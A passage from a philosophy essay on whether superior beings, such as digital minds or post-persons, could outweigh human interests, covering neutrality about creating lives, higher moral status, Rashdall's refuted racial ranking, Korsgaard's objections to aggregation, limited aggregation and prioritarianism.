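If we accept both claims, we must also accept that many futures are incomparable. Suppose that the all-human future and the future after one replacement are equally good. Suppose we then improve the life of one of the ten superior beings and change nothing else. The improved future is better than the original, so it must also be better than the all-human future. But it isn't better for anyone than the all-human future, because the being whose life we improved doesn't exist there. So the two futures we began with can't be equally good, and since neither is better, they must be incomparable. We can use the same argument to show that nearly any two futures containing different people are incomparable.

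Replacing humanity would then be neither an improvement nor a change for the worse. The same is true of a decision by everyone alive today to have no children, provided that we didn't mind. A flourishing human future would be no better than a lifeless planet. Anyone who adopts a strong person-affecting view to protect humanity's future has to accept that, on this view, there is no value in protecting it for the sake of the people who would live in it.

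### Greedy neutrality

Broome argues that neutrality often fails even to protect people who already exist from being made worse off for the sake of new ones.

Broome interprets the intuition as the claim that, for a wide range of lives, neither very bad nor, perhaps, extremely good, adding such a life makes the world neither better nor worse. The worlds with and without the new person can't be exactly equally good, because improving her life within this neutral range would then make the world with her better than the world without her. So he considers a looser relation. Sartre described a student who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French Forces. Neither option seems better, and they don't seem equally good either. Perhaps the same is true of worlds with and without an extra person.

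Applied to the creation case, with a small adjustment, Broome's argument requires three outcomes:

| Outcome | The hundred people | The superior being |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 100 each | does not exist |
| Empty life | 100 each | 0 |
| Policy | 90 each | 1,000 |

The second outcome adds a being whose life is neither good nor bad for it. If that addition is neutral, the second outcome is no worse than having no policy. The being exists in both the second and third outcomes, so the choice between them is an improvement case, in which the people lose 1,000 units and the being gains 1,000. According to the equal-weight claim, these two outcomes are equally good, so adopting the policy is no worse than not adopting it.

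This is a strange result for someone who believes in neutrality. The policy takes 1,000 units from the people, which is bad, and creates a happy being, which is supposedly neutral. A bad thing and a neutral thing should be bad overall. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because the new life can cancel the badness of the loss, even though it was supposed to have no value that could offset anything.

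Broome assumes only that, if the new individual exists in both outcomes, a large enough gain to her could outweigh the loss to the others, so the argument doesn't depend on the equal-weight claim. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each individual's wellbeing would not accept 1,000 units as enough, but would accept about 2,630.

Rabinowicz describes a theory, neutral-range utilitarianism, that lets us calculate such cases. For each level *w* in the neutral range, we value an outcome as a critical-level view would, subtracting *w* from the worth of each life. One outcome is better than another only if its value is higher for every *w* in the range. Since the same hundred people exist with or without the policy, their *w*'s cancel out. If the being's life is worth *G*, adopting the policy changes the value of the outcome by *G* − 1,000 − *w*. The next table uses a hypothetical neutral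 range of 0 to 200.

| Value of the being's life | Change if *w* = 0 | Change if *w* = 200 | Outcome with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | −100 | −300 | worse |
| 1,000 | 0 | −200 | neither better nor worse |
| 1,100 | +100 | −100 | neither better nor worse |
| 1,300 | +300 | +100 | better |

The gain in the running case is the smallest that keeps the policy from being worse. Above 1,200 units, the policy is an improvement. Steele, in *Neutrality and Longtermism*, considers a neutral range with no upper limit, which would mean the policy could never be better. But it would not be worse either, however much the people lost, as long as the being's life was worth at least as much as the loss.

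A neutral range with no upper limit is also hardest to accept when applied to superior beings. Broome says that some people who are neutral about adding ordinary lives may think it good to add a person whose life is extremely good. If we can ever make beings whose lives are ten or a hundred times as good as ours, their lives will be the first to fall above the range.

Broome thinks greedy neutrality leads to absurd conclusions on a large scale. He expects global warming to kill tens of millions of people and to change the size of the world's population for as long as there are people, though we can't say in which direction. If changes in population are neutral but can cancel other harms, we may have to conclude that global warming is not bad on the whole. Broome therefore gives up the neutral range and accepts at most a single neutral level, above which every new life makes the world better.

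Rabinowicz replies that "neutral" is ambiguous. It can describe a change that makes no difference to the value of the world, or one that makes the world neither better nor worse. Adding a person is neutral only in the second sense, which doesn't imply that we may ignore the addition when other things change too. On his account, two outcomes are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, also defends the idea that adding people can leave the world on a par with how it was. Rabinowicz adds that Broome's own theory isn't much more help in practice, because Broome thinks it is indeterminate where the single neutral level lies. Many large changes will then be neither determinately better nor determinately worse.

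This reply seems to me a good defence of neutrality as a consistent view, but it does little to help the hundred people, who wanted to be able to say that creating the being would not make up for what they lose. If the outcomes are on a par, the people may prefer to keep their 1,000 units, but an official who prefers the outcome with the being in it is not mistaken about its value.

Broome himself suggests that part of the intuition may still hold as a claim about responsibility. A couple might make the world better by having a child, yet do nothing wrong by choosing not to.

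### From not worsening the future to improving it

Frick develops a theory of this kind. It is directly relevant to Shiller's argument that if we must not make the future much worse for our own benefit, we should also make it much better when that requires little sacrifice from us.

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, proposes that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. He thinks that earlier defences of the asymmetry went wrong by asking *whose* well-being matters while keeping the utilitarian assumption that if well-being matters at all, we have reason to bring more of it about. He compares well-being to promises. I have reason to keep a promise I have made, and reason not to make one I know I will break, but no reason to make promises just in order to keep them. In the same way, we have reason to see to it that *if* someone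 exists, her life goes well. We can comply by creating a happy person or by creating nobody, but not by creating a miserable person. Frick presents this as a middle way between narrow person-affecting views and views that count all possible well-being alike.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise Frick's theory in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, though they find it more plausible than earlier accounts. According to *Against Conditional Beneficence*, Frick conflates two distinctions. A reason can be directed at an individual, meaning that we act for her sake and not to raise total well-being, without being conditional on her existence. If so, we could reject the view that people are mere containers for well-being and still have reason to create someone for her own sake.

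If Frick is right, the being's happiness gives us no reason to create it in the creation case, and the people's loss is uncompensated. But Shiller's step is about a different choice, since both of his principles concern future generations and assume that there will be some. If somebody is going to exist anyway, Frick also wants to say that we have reason to choose the better life, as the woman in his example does. Shiller compares his view to Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. That principle applies to which child people should have if they have one, and doesn't require them to have any.

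So Shiller's step is fairly secure as long as it concerns the quality of the lives that will exist. It doesn't show that we have reason to create happy beings where there would otherwise be nobody. It also doesn't show that ten superior beings count for more than one just because there are more of them, since in Frick's example the woman has one child either way.

Shiller also argued that future benefits must be able to offset future harms. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer offers a view that allows this without obliging anyone to make sacrifices to create happy lives. He holds that the suffering in a life gives us a reason that can require us not to create it, while the happiness gives us only a reason that can permit us to.

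A hybrid view gives up the asymmetry but keeps some of its appeal. On this view, we have strong reasons to care about individuals who exist or will exist anyway, and weaker, impersonal reasons to add good lives to the world. This explains why someone who walks past a drowning child can't make up for it by having an extra child of her own, and why a flourishing future is better than a lifeless planet.

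Suppose that a unit of well-being in a life we create counts for a fifth as much as a unit for someone who exists anyway. The being's 1,000 units in the creation case then count as 200, which is less than the loss of 1,000, so the policy makes things worse. The equal-weight claim is then false, but a being whose life was worth more than 5,000 units would still outweigh the loss.

The discount is a much weaker objection to replacement. If humanity dwindles over several generations, as Shiller proposes, the missing humans are people who were never born, so their well-being is discounted at the same rate as that of the superior beings who replace them. One unborn human with a life worth 100 units counts for 20, and ten superior beings with lives worth 10,000 each count for 20,000, so the ratio is still a thousand to one. Only harms to people already alive keep their full weight, and Shiller's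 proposal applies only when those harms are comparatively small.

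## Could superior beings matter more than we do?

The equal-weight claim gives each unit of a superior being's well-being the same weight as a unit of ours. People who doubt this usually suspect that we matter more. But they often rank humans above animals because we can plan, reason and understand ourselves, and a superior being might do all of these things far better. The same reasoning may therefore support ranking such a being above us.

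Having a higher rank is different from having stronger interests. A doctor with one dose of painkiller might give it to a man facing three hours of pain rather than a woman facing one. He has a stronger interest in the dose, but the doctor isn't treating him as more important. The doctor would be treating him as more important if both patients faced an hour of equal pain and she thought his hour mattered three times as much as the woman's.

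The figures in the running case already reflect how strong each interest is, and status multiplies them. If the being's interests count three times as much as the people's, its gain of 1,000 units counts as 3,000, and a gain of about 333 is enough to make up for the people's loss of 1,000. The people would have to gain 3,000 units to make up for a loss of 1,000 to the being. Strength and status can also combine. If the being were a super-beneficiary and gained 10,000 units from something that made the people lose 1,000, its gain would count as 30,000.

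Shulman and Bostrom mostly set aside super-patients, beings with a higher moral status than ours, because their argument relies only on the less controversial assumption that digital minds could have at least our moral status. They note that some philosophers think humans have full moral status, which nothing could exceed. Kagan disagrees because the psychological capacities that supposedly give us our status could exist to a superhuman degree.

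In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Kagan also argues that status affects who counts as badly off. Even a contented mouse has a life worth much less than ours, so a prioritarian who ignored status might have to divert enormous resources from people to mice. Kagan finds this unbelievable and suggests judging how badly off an individual is relative to its status. In the improvement case, the people had priority because their lives were worth 100 units and the being's life was worth 1,000. But if the being has ten times our status, it starts out no better off than the people on Kagan's measure, so they no longer have priority.

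### One threshold for all persons

Philosophers often treat the moral status of persons as the highest there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* calls this "full moral status" and says it is usually taken to include a very strong presumption against destroying a being or experimenting on it.

Allen Buchanan doubts that any being could have a higher moral status than a person. On the account he favours in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), a person is a being with the capacity for practical rationality, who can hold others accountable and answer for her own conduct. He assumes that everyone who has the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status, so someone who reasons brilliantly about her obligations has no higher status than someone who reasons badly about them. Buchanan thinks that improving a person's reasoning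 would presumably produce an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher status.

If the superior being is a person, Buchanan's view fits the equal-weight claim well. The being would have the same status as a human, though it could still have far more to gain or lose. But some superior beings might not be persons. On some theories of well-being, a mind in continuous bliss could have a much better life than ours without ever forming a plan or giving a reason. It would fall below Buchanan's threshold, and its 1,000 units might count for less than ours.

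Agar (2012) argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that there could be "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than persons, and that it would be wrong to risk creating them. He uses Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds against Buchanan. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement in the relevant capacities affects status, while beyond a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but greater ones could.

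Agar compares weak thresholds to the placement test at a Spanish school. Students in the intermediate class vary in ability, but not by enough to put any of them in the advanced class. Human persons may likewise vary in ability, but not by enough to differ in moral status. Our equality with one another is therefore compatible with either kind of threshold, and we can't infer from it whether a much more capable being would have the same status.

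A school needs a pass mark, so two students who are one mark apart can end up in different classes. That hardly matters in a language school. But if people enhanced themselves in many small steps until some became post-persons, one of two almost identical individuals would have a much stronger claim to protection than the other. We could avoid this by letting status rise smoothly with capacity, but then the small differences in capacity among humans would affect their status too.

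### Can a being be more than inviolable?

Persons are supposed to be inviolable already, so it isn't obvious what further protection a post-person could have. Agar draws on Jeff McMahan's work on cognitive enhancement to answer this. McMahan denies that persons are absolutely inviolable. It would be permissible, for example, to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant if that were the only way to stop its reactor from destroying a town. If inviolability comes in degrees, other beings could have more of it than we do. Perhaps saving a thousand people could justify killing one innocent person, but it would take saving ten thousand to justify killing one post-person.

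This seems coherent, but it doesn't support the threefold multiplier, because a being can have stronger protection against harm without its benefits counting for more. It might be wrong to kill a post-person to save ten thousand humans, even if we had no more reason to relieve its headache than a human's. In the running case nobody proposes to harm the superior being, so extra inviolability would not give its 1,000 units more weight. A defender of super-patients needs Kagan's stronger view that status affects the weight of every interest.

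### Stones, sheep and persons

Buchanan's most serious challenge is that nobody can describe what the higher status would depend on. He warns that our failure to imagine such a status doesn't make the idea incoherent, but without some account of it, he remains unconvinced that the status is possible.

Agar replies that we should expect to be unable to describe the criteria for a higher moral status than ours. If a cognitive capacity determines status, those who lack the capacity can't properly understand it. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the key steps of the proof, however haltingly. Similarly, if we really understood the reasoning that made someone a post-person, we could do some of it ourselves, so we would be post-persons too. Agar recognises that this doesn't show that such criteria exist, since we would be equally unable to describe them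 if they didn't.

Agar offers an inductive argument for moral statuses higher than ours. Rocks have zero moral status, sentient animals such as sheep and toads have some, and persons have more. He also sees no upper limit to practical reasoning. Knowledge of English is limited to what its speakers collectively know, but there is always more mathematics to discover, and he thinks practical reasoning is like mathematics in this respect. Since the narrow range of minds we have encountered includes three statuses, it would be surprising if the vast range above us contained no others. Agar compares this to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which extrapolates from a single inhabited planet, whereas he has three examples.

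*Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?* argues that the induction fails. This seems right, because we can explain each of the steps we know about. A sheep matters in a way that a stone doesn't because it can suffer. A person can also demand reasons for how others treat her, and they can demand reasons from her. These explanations justify treating the differences as differences in status. Agar has no such explanation for the next step, whereas astronomers have some idea of what they are looking for.

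The three examples are also weaker evidence than they appear. A stone has no interests, so Agar has only one example of a step from interests that count to interests that count for more. If an unlimited range of capacities makes a fourth status likely, the same reasoning makes a fifth and a sixth likely. There might then be no highest status, so every post-person would rank below some possible being, just as we supposedly do.

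Agar thinks we should defer, in principle, to the moral judgments of sincere beings who reason better than we do. It seems absurd to him that 0.999… equals 1, but he believes it because he defers to better mathematicians. Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, takes deference much further. He argues that we can imagine post-persons as morally enhanced beings. In his view, even if they decided to annihilate us, their decision would necessarily be morally superior to our wish to keep existing.

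Rakić's conclusion follows only if a morally enhanced being can't be wrong about such a question. If we define moral enhancement to guarantee this, we can't know whether any being we could make would qualify. Better moral judgment also doesn't obviously give someone's interests more weight. For example, even if we ought to take a saint's advice, the saint's toothache is no worse than a scoundrel's.

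### If capacities rank us above animals

Many people accept that a sheep's interests count for less than a person's because the person has greater mental capacities. According to the parity argument, if greater capacities place humans above animals, still greater ones should place other beings above humans, unless something stops the ranking from continuing. This argument doesn't depend on induction.

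One answer is that persons differ from animals in kind, not just in degree. Persons can ask each other to justify how they are treated and can owe each other justifications, while a sheep can do neither. A superior being might give much better justifications than ours, but it would still owe them to us, because we can already ask for and give them. This is the most convincing answer, since it explains why the threshold for full status is where it is. But it leaves infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities below the threshold, unless something else gives them full status. It also doesn't rule out a further difference in kind that we can't imagine, although the mere possibility of one is little reason to believe in it.

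We could protect all humans by basing an individual's status on the capacities that are normal for its kind. But a typical superior being would then outrank every human. If we base status on being human instead, regardless of capacities, no superior being outranks us. But then we have to give a lower status to a being that can love, suffer and argue with us, just because it belongs to another species. We also lose our original reason for ranking humans above animals, which was supposed to be about capacities.

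We could also deny that greater capacities ever raise status. Equal pains would then matter equally, whether felt by a sheep, a child or a superior being. This fits Sidgwick's argument about universal good and rules out super-patients, so it is the simplest way to defend the second assumption. Many people will find it hard to accept that a minute of a child's pain matters no more than an equally bad minute of a sheep's. We could still say that the child usually has more to lose by dying, since she has more good life ahead of her.

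The remaining option is to accept that superior beings could matter more than we do, but this is hard to reconcile with equality among humans. Some people reason, plan and understand themselves better than others. If moral status rises with these capacities, their interests should count for slightly more. A hospital might then have to give its last bed to a brilliant patient rather than a dull one who would benefit equally, and hardly anyone thinks it should.

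Kagan accepts the hierarchy but tries to avoid this result. He thinks animals have different levels of status while all persons have the same one. He defends this partly on practical grounds, arguing that we couldn't measure everyone's capacities or agree about the results, so we need a small number of levels that we can apply. He also gives some extra status to individuals who are not persons but could have been, which raises the status of humans with severe disabilities.

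This may be good enough for practical purposes, but it makes human equality depend partly on our inability to measure people's capacities exactly. A superior being that could do so would have less need of Kagan's broad levels. Most people who believe in human equality think it would still hold if such measurements were easy, so they have a reason to prefer an account on which differences in capacity between people don't matter at all. On such an account, it is harder to see how a larger difference of the same sort could place someone above us.

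So the parity argument means that someone who discounts animals' interests because animals have lesser capacities can't just assume that human interests have the greatest possible weight. It doesn't prove that there could be super-patients.

### Nozick's hierarchy

In another part of the chapter on utility monsters in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes a hierarchy with three statuses:

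- **Top.** Nobody may sacrifice the being for the sake of any other.
- **Middle.** Others may sacrifice the being, but only for the sake of beings higher on the scale.
- **Bottom.** Others may sacrifice the being for the sake of beings at the same level or higher.

Nozick suggests that humans may be in the middle, mattering more than animals but less than superior beings. If we never met or affected any higher beings, we wouldn't notice. Nobody could justify sacrificing one person for another, so the prohibition on sacrificing people would seem absolute. This theory agrees with the theory that puts humans at the top about every case people have actually faced, and the two differ only when there are superior beings to consider.

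Nozick imagines visitors from another planet who go through all our stages of moral development in childhood. They say they then go through fourteen more, which we are too primitive to understand, and that from their mature standpoint they can see that it is permissible to sacrifice us for their well-being. He points out that a later stage isn't always better, since people also pass through earlier stages to reach senility. But he doesn't think we can simply dismiss the visitors, because we know we may be wrong. He also asks whether *we* may sacrifice one another for their benefit. The official who has to decide about the hundred people faces this question.

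Agar thinks that if post-persons arrived, we would no longer have the highest moral status. He distinguishes supreme emergencies, in which sacrificing someone prevents great harm, from supreme opportunities, in which it would bring great benefits. We think it can be right to sacrifice persons in an emergency, but not to experiment on them without restraint just because the medical benefits would be enormous. We might object to such experiments because persons are capable of practical reason, in which case the arrival of post-persons would change nothing. Or we might object because persons have the highest status of anyone involved, which would no longer be true if post-persons existed.

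Agar prefers the highest-status explanation because we already feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys to treat human diseases. But these examples fit the other explanation just as well, since carrots and monkeys aren't capable of practical reason. As Nozick saw, we can't use the cases we have encountered to choose between theories that agree about all of them. Someone who thinks it wrong to perform painful and lethal experiments on monkeys also won't accept all of Agar's evidence.

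But if he is right, our position could be much worse than the threefold multiplier suggests, because emergencies are rare and opportunities are always available. Post-persons descended from humans might find us ideal subjects for medical research, because our bodies would resemble theirs. Agar doubts that we would share fairly in the results. Researchers use monkeys to study Parkinson's disease, but we wouldn't put a monkey ahead of a human on the waiting list for the treatment.

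Agar assumes that post-persons would respect our moral status and never treat us worse than we deserved, but he objects to creating them. They would be especially needy in a moral sense, because their needs would take precedence over ours. Since we have no obligation to create them, we can avoid having to meet those needs.

This argument relies on part of the procreation asymmetry. If the good in a post-person's life counts fully in favour of creating it, a higher status strengthens the case for creation, and the gain could outweigh what we lose. But suppose a unit of well-being in a life we create counts for only a fifth as much. With threefold status, the being's 1,000 units then count as 600 in favour of creating it, which isn't enough to make up for the 1,000 that people lose. Once the being exists, though, a further gain of 1,000 counts as 3,000. We could therefore be right not to create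 it, yet have to make the same sacrifice for it if somebody else did.

Douglas agrees that creating such beings might leave ordinary humans less immune to permissible harm, but he denies that this must make the overall distribution of immunity worse. The new beings would have a great deal of immunity, and an impartial judge would have to consider theirs as well as ours. This is a good reply to anyone who objects on behalf of all beings, but it won't reassure someone who objects because she would lose protection herself. Whether she has a special reason to care about that loss depends on the case for partiality.

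### Rashdall and the "higher" races

In *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907), the philosopher Hastings Rashdall ranked human lives by race. He argued that improving social conditions for what he called the higher races required excluding competition from the lower ones. He wrote that the well-being of countless Chinese and Black people, and perhaps eventually their existence, would have to be sacrificed so that a much smaller number of white people could have a higher life. He introduced this as a case in which probably nobody would hesitate.

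Rashdall's argument doesn't require white people to have a higher moral status. He thought that one person's good should count the same as the *like* good of anyone else, which is close to the equal-weight claim. But he also ranked virtue above intellectual activity, and both above mere pleasure, and thought that a life containing more of the higher goods is more valuable in itself. So refusing to give anyone's interests extra weight isn't enough to avoid conclusions like his, because a false belief about how good different people's lives are, or could be, can do as much harm.

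His racial premise was false. Chinese and Black people were not naturally limited to worse lives, and where their circumstances were worse, this was often because of the kind of policy he was defending. He also treated each race as if all its members had the same level of life, although individuals within any race differ enormously. His argument was also incomplete by his own standards. He accepted that enough of a lower good could outweigh a smaller amount of a higher one, so he needed to show that the lower good of countless people could not outweigh the higher good of relatively few.

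Rashdall's reasoning would be wrong even if his facts were right. If some group of people really did have worse lives than everyone else, and nothing could be done about it, it would still be monstrous to drive them out of existence so that a smaller group could flourish even more. So besides correcting Rashdall's facts, we have to reject the step from the claim that one life is better than another to the claim that we may sacrifice the worse life for the better.

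That doesn't refute every ranking of kinds. A superior being might have a better life than any human, as we stipulated for the one in the running case, and we can admit this without concluding that anyone may impose a loss on us for its sake. Rashdall's example is also evidence about who should do the ranking. He confidently placed his own group at the top and expected his readers to agree. This is a reason to be wary of post-persons who assure us that they matter more than we do, and equally of humans who are sure that nothing could matter more than us.

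## Can gains and losses be added up across different kinds of being?

The running case is a tie because a hundred losses of 10 units cancel one gain of 1,000. Even if the superior being has the same moral status as we do, adding them this way could still be a mistake. There may be no unit that measures both kinds of life, or there may be one but no good reason to add up gains and losses across separate individuals.

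### Good for whom?

Korsgaard raises both doubts. Her book on our obligations to animals, *Fellow Creatures* (2018), begins with the common belief that humans matter more than animals. She asks to whom we are supposed to matter more. In her summary of the book, *Précis of Fellow Creatures* (2022), she calls value "tethered", meaning that anything good is good for someone and anything important is important to someone. A woman's life matters more to her than a rabbit's does, but the rabbit's life matters more to the rabbit. Ranking the two would require a standpoint that belongs to neither of them, and Korsgaard thinks there isn't one.

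Korsgaard argues that when a rabbit dies, it loses all the value there is for it, because its life contains everything that can ever be good or bad for it, except possibly the lives of its offspring. She is answering the objection that a rabbit has no idea of its life as a whole and so can't care about it as much as we care about ours. Nagel quotes her answer in his review of her book for The New York Review of Books.

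The same reasoning protects us against the claims of superior beings. A superior being might understand its life far better than we understand ours, but each of us would still lose everything by dying, and anyone who says the being is more important has to say to whom. This is a better defence against super-patients than the claim that humans have the highest status, because it doesn't require us to rank above anything. But it doesn't permit us to ignore superior beings. Korsgaard, following Kant, argues that when we act, we treat our own good as something everyone has reason to respect, and that we do this simply because things can be good or bad for us. We must therefore treat the good of any other such creature in the same way.

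Korsgaard also denies that one kind of creature has a better life than another. What is good for a creature depends on its nature, and an animal that can't appreciate music is no worse off without it. Sebo (2019), in another review of the book, gives the example of his dog Smoky. Sebo is better off with a human life and Smoky with a dog's, and any change big enough to reverse this for Smoky would leave a different animal in his place. If this is right, pleasures and insights that only a superior being could have are not missing from our lives, and it is a mistake to score its life at 1,000 units and each of ours at 100 because of them.

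But as Sebo notes, Korsgaard allows us to compare two creatures' lives by their share of goods that both need, such as food and water. This exception may be broad. Suppose a superior being enjoys friendship and conversation much as we do, but for a thousand years instead of eighty. We can compare its life with ours using only things that are good for both of us. So Korsgaard's argument is much weaker against beings who simply have more of what we already want than against beings whose lives are supposed to be better because they contain something we can't appreciate.

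Korsgaard has a separate objection to adding up gains and losses. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025), she imagines that Adam and Bella each have 6 units of happiness. Giving some of Adam's chocolate to Bella would leave him with 5 units and her with 9, raising the total from 12 to 14. Korsgaard thinks this is better for Bella and worse for Adam, and that there is nothing more to say, since nobody called Adam-plus-Bella exists to enjoy the total. In her view, goodness is a relation between a thing and the individual it is good for, so adding Adam's good to Bella's detaches each good from the person who made it good.

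The fact that goods belong to someone doesn't rule out adding them up, because we often add up things that exist only in relation to someone. A bankrupt person owes each debt to a particular creditor, and we can still work out what she owes altogether, although she owes the total to nobody. Sebo replies to Korsgaard along these lines, saying that pleasures can be good for the individuals who have them and that the goodness of the aggregate can derive from the goodness of those pleasures. Korsgaard therefore needs a moral reason for not adding goods up.

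She also has to tell us what to do when goods conflict. She accepts that we can compare the sizes of benefits, at least when the same things are good for everyone concerned. We should save one person's life instead of giving chocolate to thousands, because the dying person has a stronger claim on us than any of the others. But in the running example, the superior being has the strongest single claim.

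Korsgaard could answer that moral reasons don't allow us to promote the good of some creatures at the expense of others. That would rule out a policy that takes 10 units from each of a hundred people, but it would equally rule out taking the 1,000 units from the being to give them back. It also gives no guidance to an official who has a new, unowned supply of energy and can use it to benefit either the people or the being. Sebo objects that Korsgaard's approach seems to offer no way of resolving conflicts like this. Korsgaard partly agrees, since she thinks nature doesn't readily conform to our moral standards, and what is good for the lion is bad for the antelope. But the official still has to decide how to use the energy.

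Korsgaard's view is more helpful for deciding which beings to create. If two possible worlds have entirely different inhabitants, neither world is better for anyone. She thinks we can still ask which one a creator should choose, because a creator would owe it to "whoever gets created" to make the world as good for them as possible. If what is good for a creature depends on its nature, this is more plausibly a duty to make a good world for whichever beings we create than a duty to create superior beings instead of humans because they have more to enjoy. She also rejects wiping out an unhappy population to make room for a happier one, because it would be better for no one and worse for those who died early.

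### One scale for different minds

Even for a good that every conscious being can share, such as pleasure, it is hard to explain what makes one individual's more intense than another's. A sceptic in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on Shulman and Bostrom's paper, suggests that the best solution may be to treat every conscious mind's greatest pleasure as equally intense. A superior being could then have longer or more frequent pleasures than we do, but its best moments would be no better than ours.

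Pain creates a problem for this proposal. Suppose one person's worst suffering is 20 times as intense as her greatest pleasure, and another's is 40 times as intense as his. We then can't give their greatest pleasures the same value and also give their worst pains the same value. The sceptic concedes that this probably defeats the simple version of the proposal.

The reader who raised this problem also suggests building a scale in steps. Two identical brains should have equally intense experiences, so we could start with a digital copy of a human brain and alter it gradually to make its pleasures stronger. The last mind in the series would have more intense pleasures than ours, but we might not be able to tell *how much* more intense, and there may be no exact answer. It would be harder still to compare ourselves with a mind built on an entirely different plan, because there might be no such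 series connecting it to us.

If we know only that the being gains between 500 and 5,000 units, we can't conclude that the policy's gains and losses are equal. So we may hardly ever know when to apply the equal-weight claim, except to beings fairly like us. This uncertainty doesn't refute the claim, which is only that a gain makes up for a loss *if* the two are the same size.

### Separate lives

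A sensible person will put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid weeks of toothache. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians apply this way of choosing within one life to a whole society, and so fail to take seriously the distinction between persons. Someone who suffers so that a different person can gain more gets nothing in return, unlike the dental patient, who gets healthy teeth. Nozick made the same complaint three years later, arguing that there is no social being who makes a sacrifice for its own greater good, only individual people, each with one life to lead.

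A gain can "make up for" a loss by compensating the people who lost or by restoring the value of the overall outcome. The hundred people get nothing back for their 10 units each, so they aren't compensated, but that would be just as true if the beneficiary were human. A defender of the equal-weight claim can mean only that the gain restores the value of the outcome. Similarly, if a vaccine saves thousands of people and kills one through a rare reaction, the lives saved don't compensate the person who dies, but we may still think the vaccination programme was worth having.

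Korsgaard doesn't accept even this weaker claim. She draws on Kant's distinction between price and dignity. If something has a price, we can replace it with an equivalent, but nothing can replace what has dignity. If we save three people instead of one just because there are more of them, she thinks we treat each of the three as equivalent to the one and so give all of them a price. She agrees with Taurek, who imagines telling a man called David to accept death so that five others can live, on the grounds that five deaths are worse than one. David may well ask "Worse for whom?" Taurek thinks tossing a coin best expresses equal concern for all six.

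*Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* argues that the charge of ignoring the separateness of persons applies to those who refuse to add up gains and losses across people. If you care about each of five people separately, you want five different things, and together those desires should move you more than one of them does. If they don't, you may only want *somebody* to survive, which treats the five people as interchangeable.

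Korsgaard has a partial answer. She thinks that if you could easily save several people but save only one, you have neglected a duty to each of the others, so she does care about every one of them. But she denies that these duties add up when they conflict. It is hard to see why they wouldn't. If each of the five people gives the rescuer a separate reason to turn the boat towards them, it would be surprising if the fifth reason made no difference once the other four were there.

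People who want to protect humanity should hesitate to give up the view that numbers count. If a rescuer can save either a hundred people or one superior being, and each of them has the same amount to lose, Taurek's method gives the being the same chance of rescue as the people. Numbers are also the people's main advantage in the running case.

### Comparing claims before adding them

T. M. Scanlon looks for a middle position in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines that Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would require interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones at once, however many millions are watching. He is more open to considering how many people are affected when the smaller harms are serious enough to be relevant to the larger one.

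Alex Voorhoeve developed this idea into a theory in 2014. Each individual with something at stake has a claim to our help. We first disregard any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Then we add up the remaining claims and satisfy those on the side with the larger total. Philosophers call this approach limited aggregation.

It protects the people well against one kind of threat. Suppose that ten thousand superior beings would gain 0.1 units each, which again comes to 1,000. Suppose also that a claim is relevant only if it is at least, say, a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. Each being's claim is a hundredth as strong as each person's, so we disregard all ten thousand claims, and the people keep what they have.

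When one being gains the whole 1,000, the same rule works against the people. The being now has the strongest claim, and each person's loss of 10 is only a hundredth of it. We therefore disregard the people's claims, and what was a tie becomes a clear win for the being. Even if a million people each lost 10 units, 10 million in total, we would still have to disregard every one of their claims.

Voorhoeve can avoid this because he thinks the strength of someone's claim also depends on how badly off she is. We can represent this by measuring a claim as a difference in the square root or the logarithm of well-being, so that a unit counts for less the more someone already has. The next table applies both measures to the improvement case, in which each person would fall from 100 to 90 and the being would rise from 1,000 to 2,000.

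| How we measure claims | Each person's claim | The being's claim | Person's claim as a share of the being's | Who wins if a relevant claim must be a tenth as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of well-being | 10 | 1,000 | 1/100 | the being |
| Square root | 0.51 | 13.1 | about 1/26 | the being |
| Logarithm | 0.105 | 0.693 | about 1/7 | the people |

So we have to give enough weight to how badly off the people are to make their claims relevant, or else accept a less demanding standard of relevance. Once their claims count at all, they easily outweigh the other side, because there are a hundred of them.

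Limited aggregation also makes it important to count minds correctly. The same commentary on Shulman and Bostrom's paper criticizes them for counting rapid copying as a route to super-beneficiaries, since copying a mind doesn't make it more efficient. Whether the gain goes to one vast mind or to ten thousand small ones hardly matters to someone who adds up well-being, but on Voorhoeve's view it can reverse the verdict. If engineers could run either arrangement on the same computers, they could strengthen the case against the people by choosing the single mind. Anyone who takes the separateness of lives seriously should expect it to matter whether a benefit goes to one individual or to many, though that may seem an odd thing for morality to depend on.

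### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians count every claim but give more weight to the gains and losses of the worse off. If we use square roots again, the people's loss is 100 × (√100 − √90), or about 51.3, and the being's gain in the improvement case is √2,000 − √1,000, or about 13.1.

| Change | Value with square roots |
|---|---|
| A hundred people fall from 100 to 90 | −51.3 |
| An existing being rises from 1,000 to 2,000 | +13.1 |
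| One new being has a life worth 1,000 | +31.6 |
| Two new beings have lives worth 1,000 each | +63.2 |

A prioritarian rejects the equal-weight claim because the policy makes the outcome worse in both the improvement case and the creation case. Her reasoning is impartial, since nothing in the calculation depends on who is human. If a hundred superior beings had lives worth 100 and one human had a life worth 1,000, she would favour the superior beings by the same calculation. Her view is therefore a counterexample to the suspicion that any resistance to the equal-weight claim must be prejudice.

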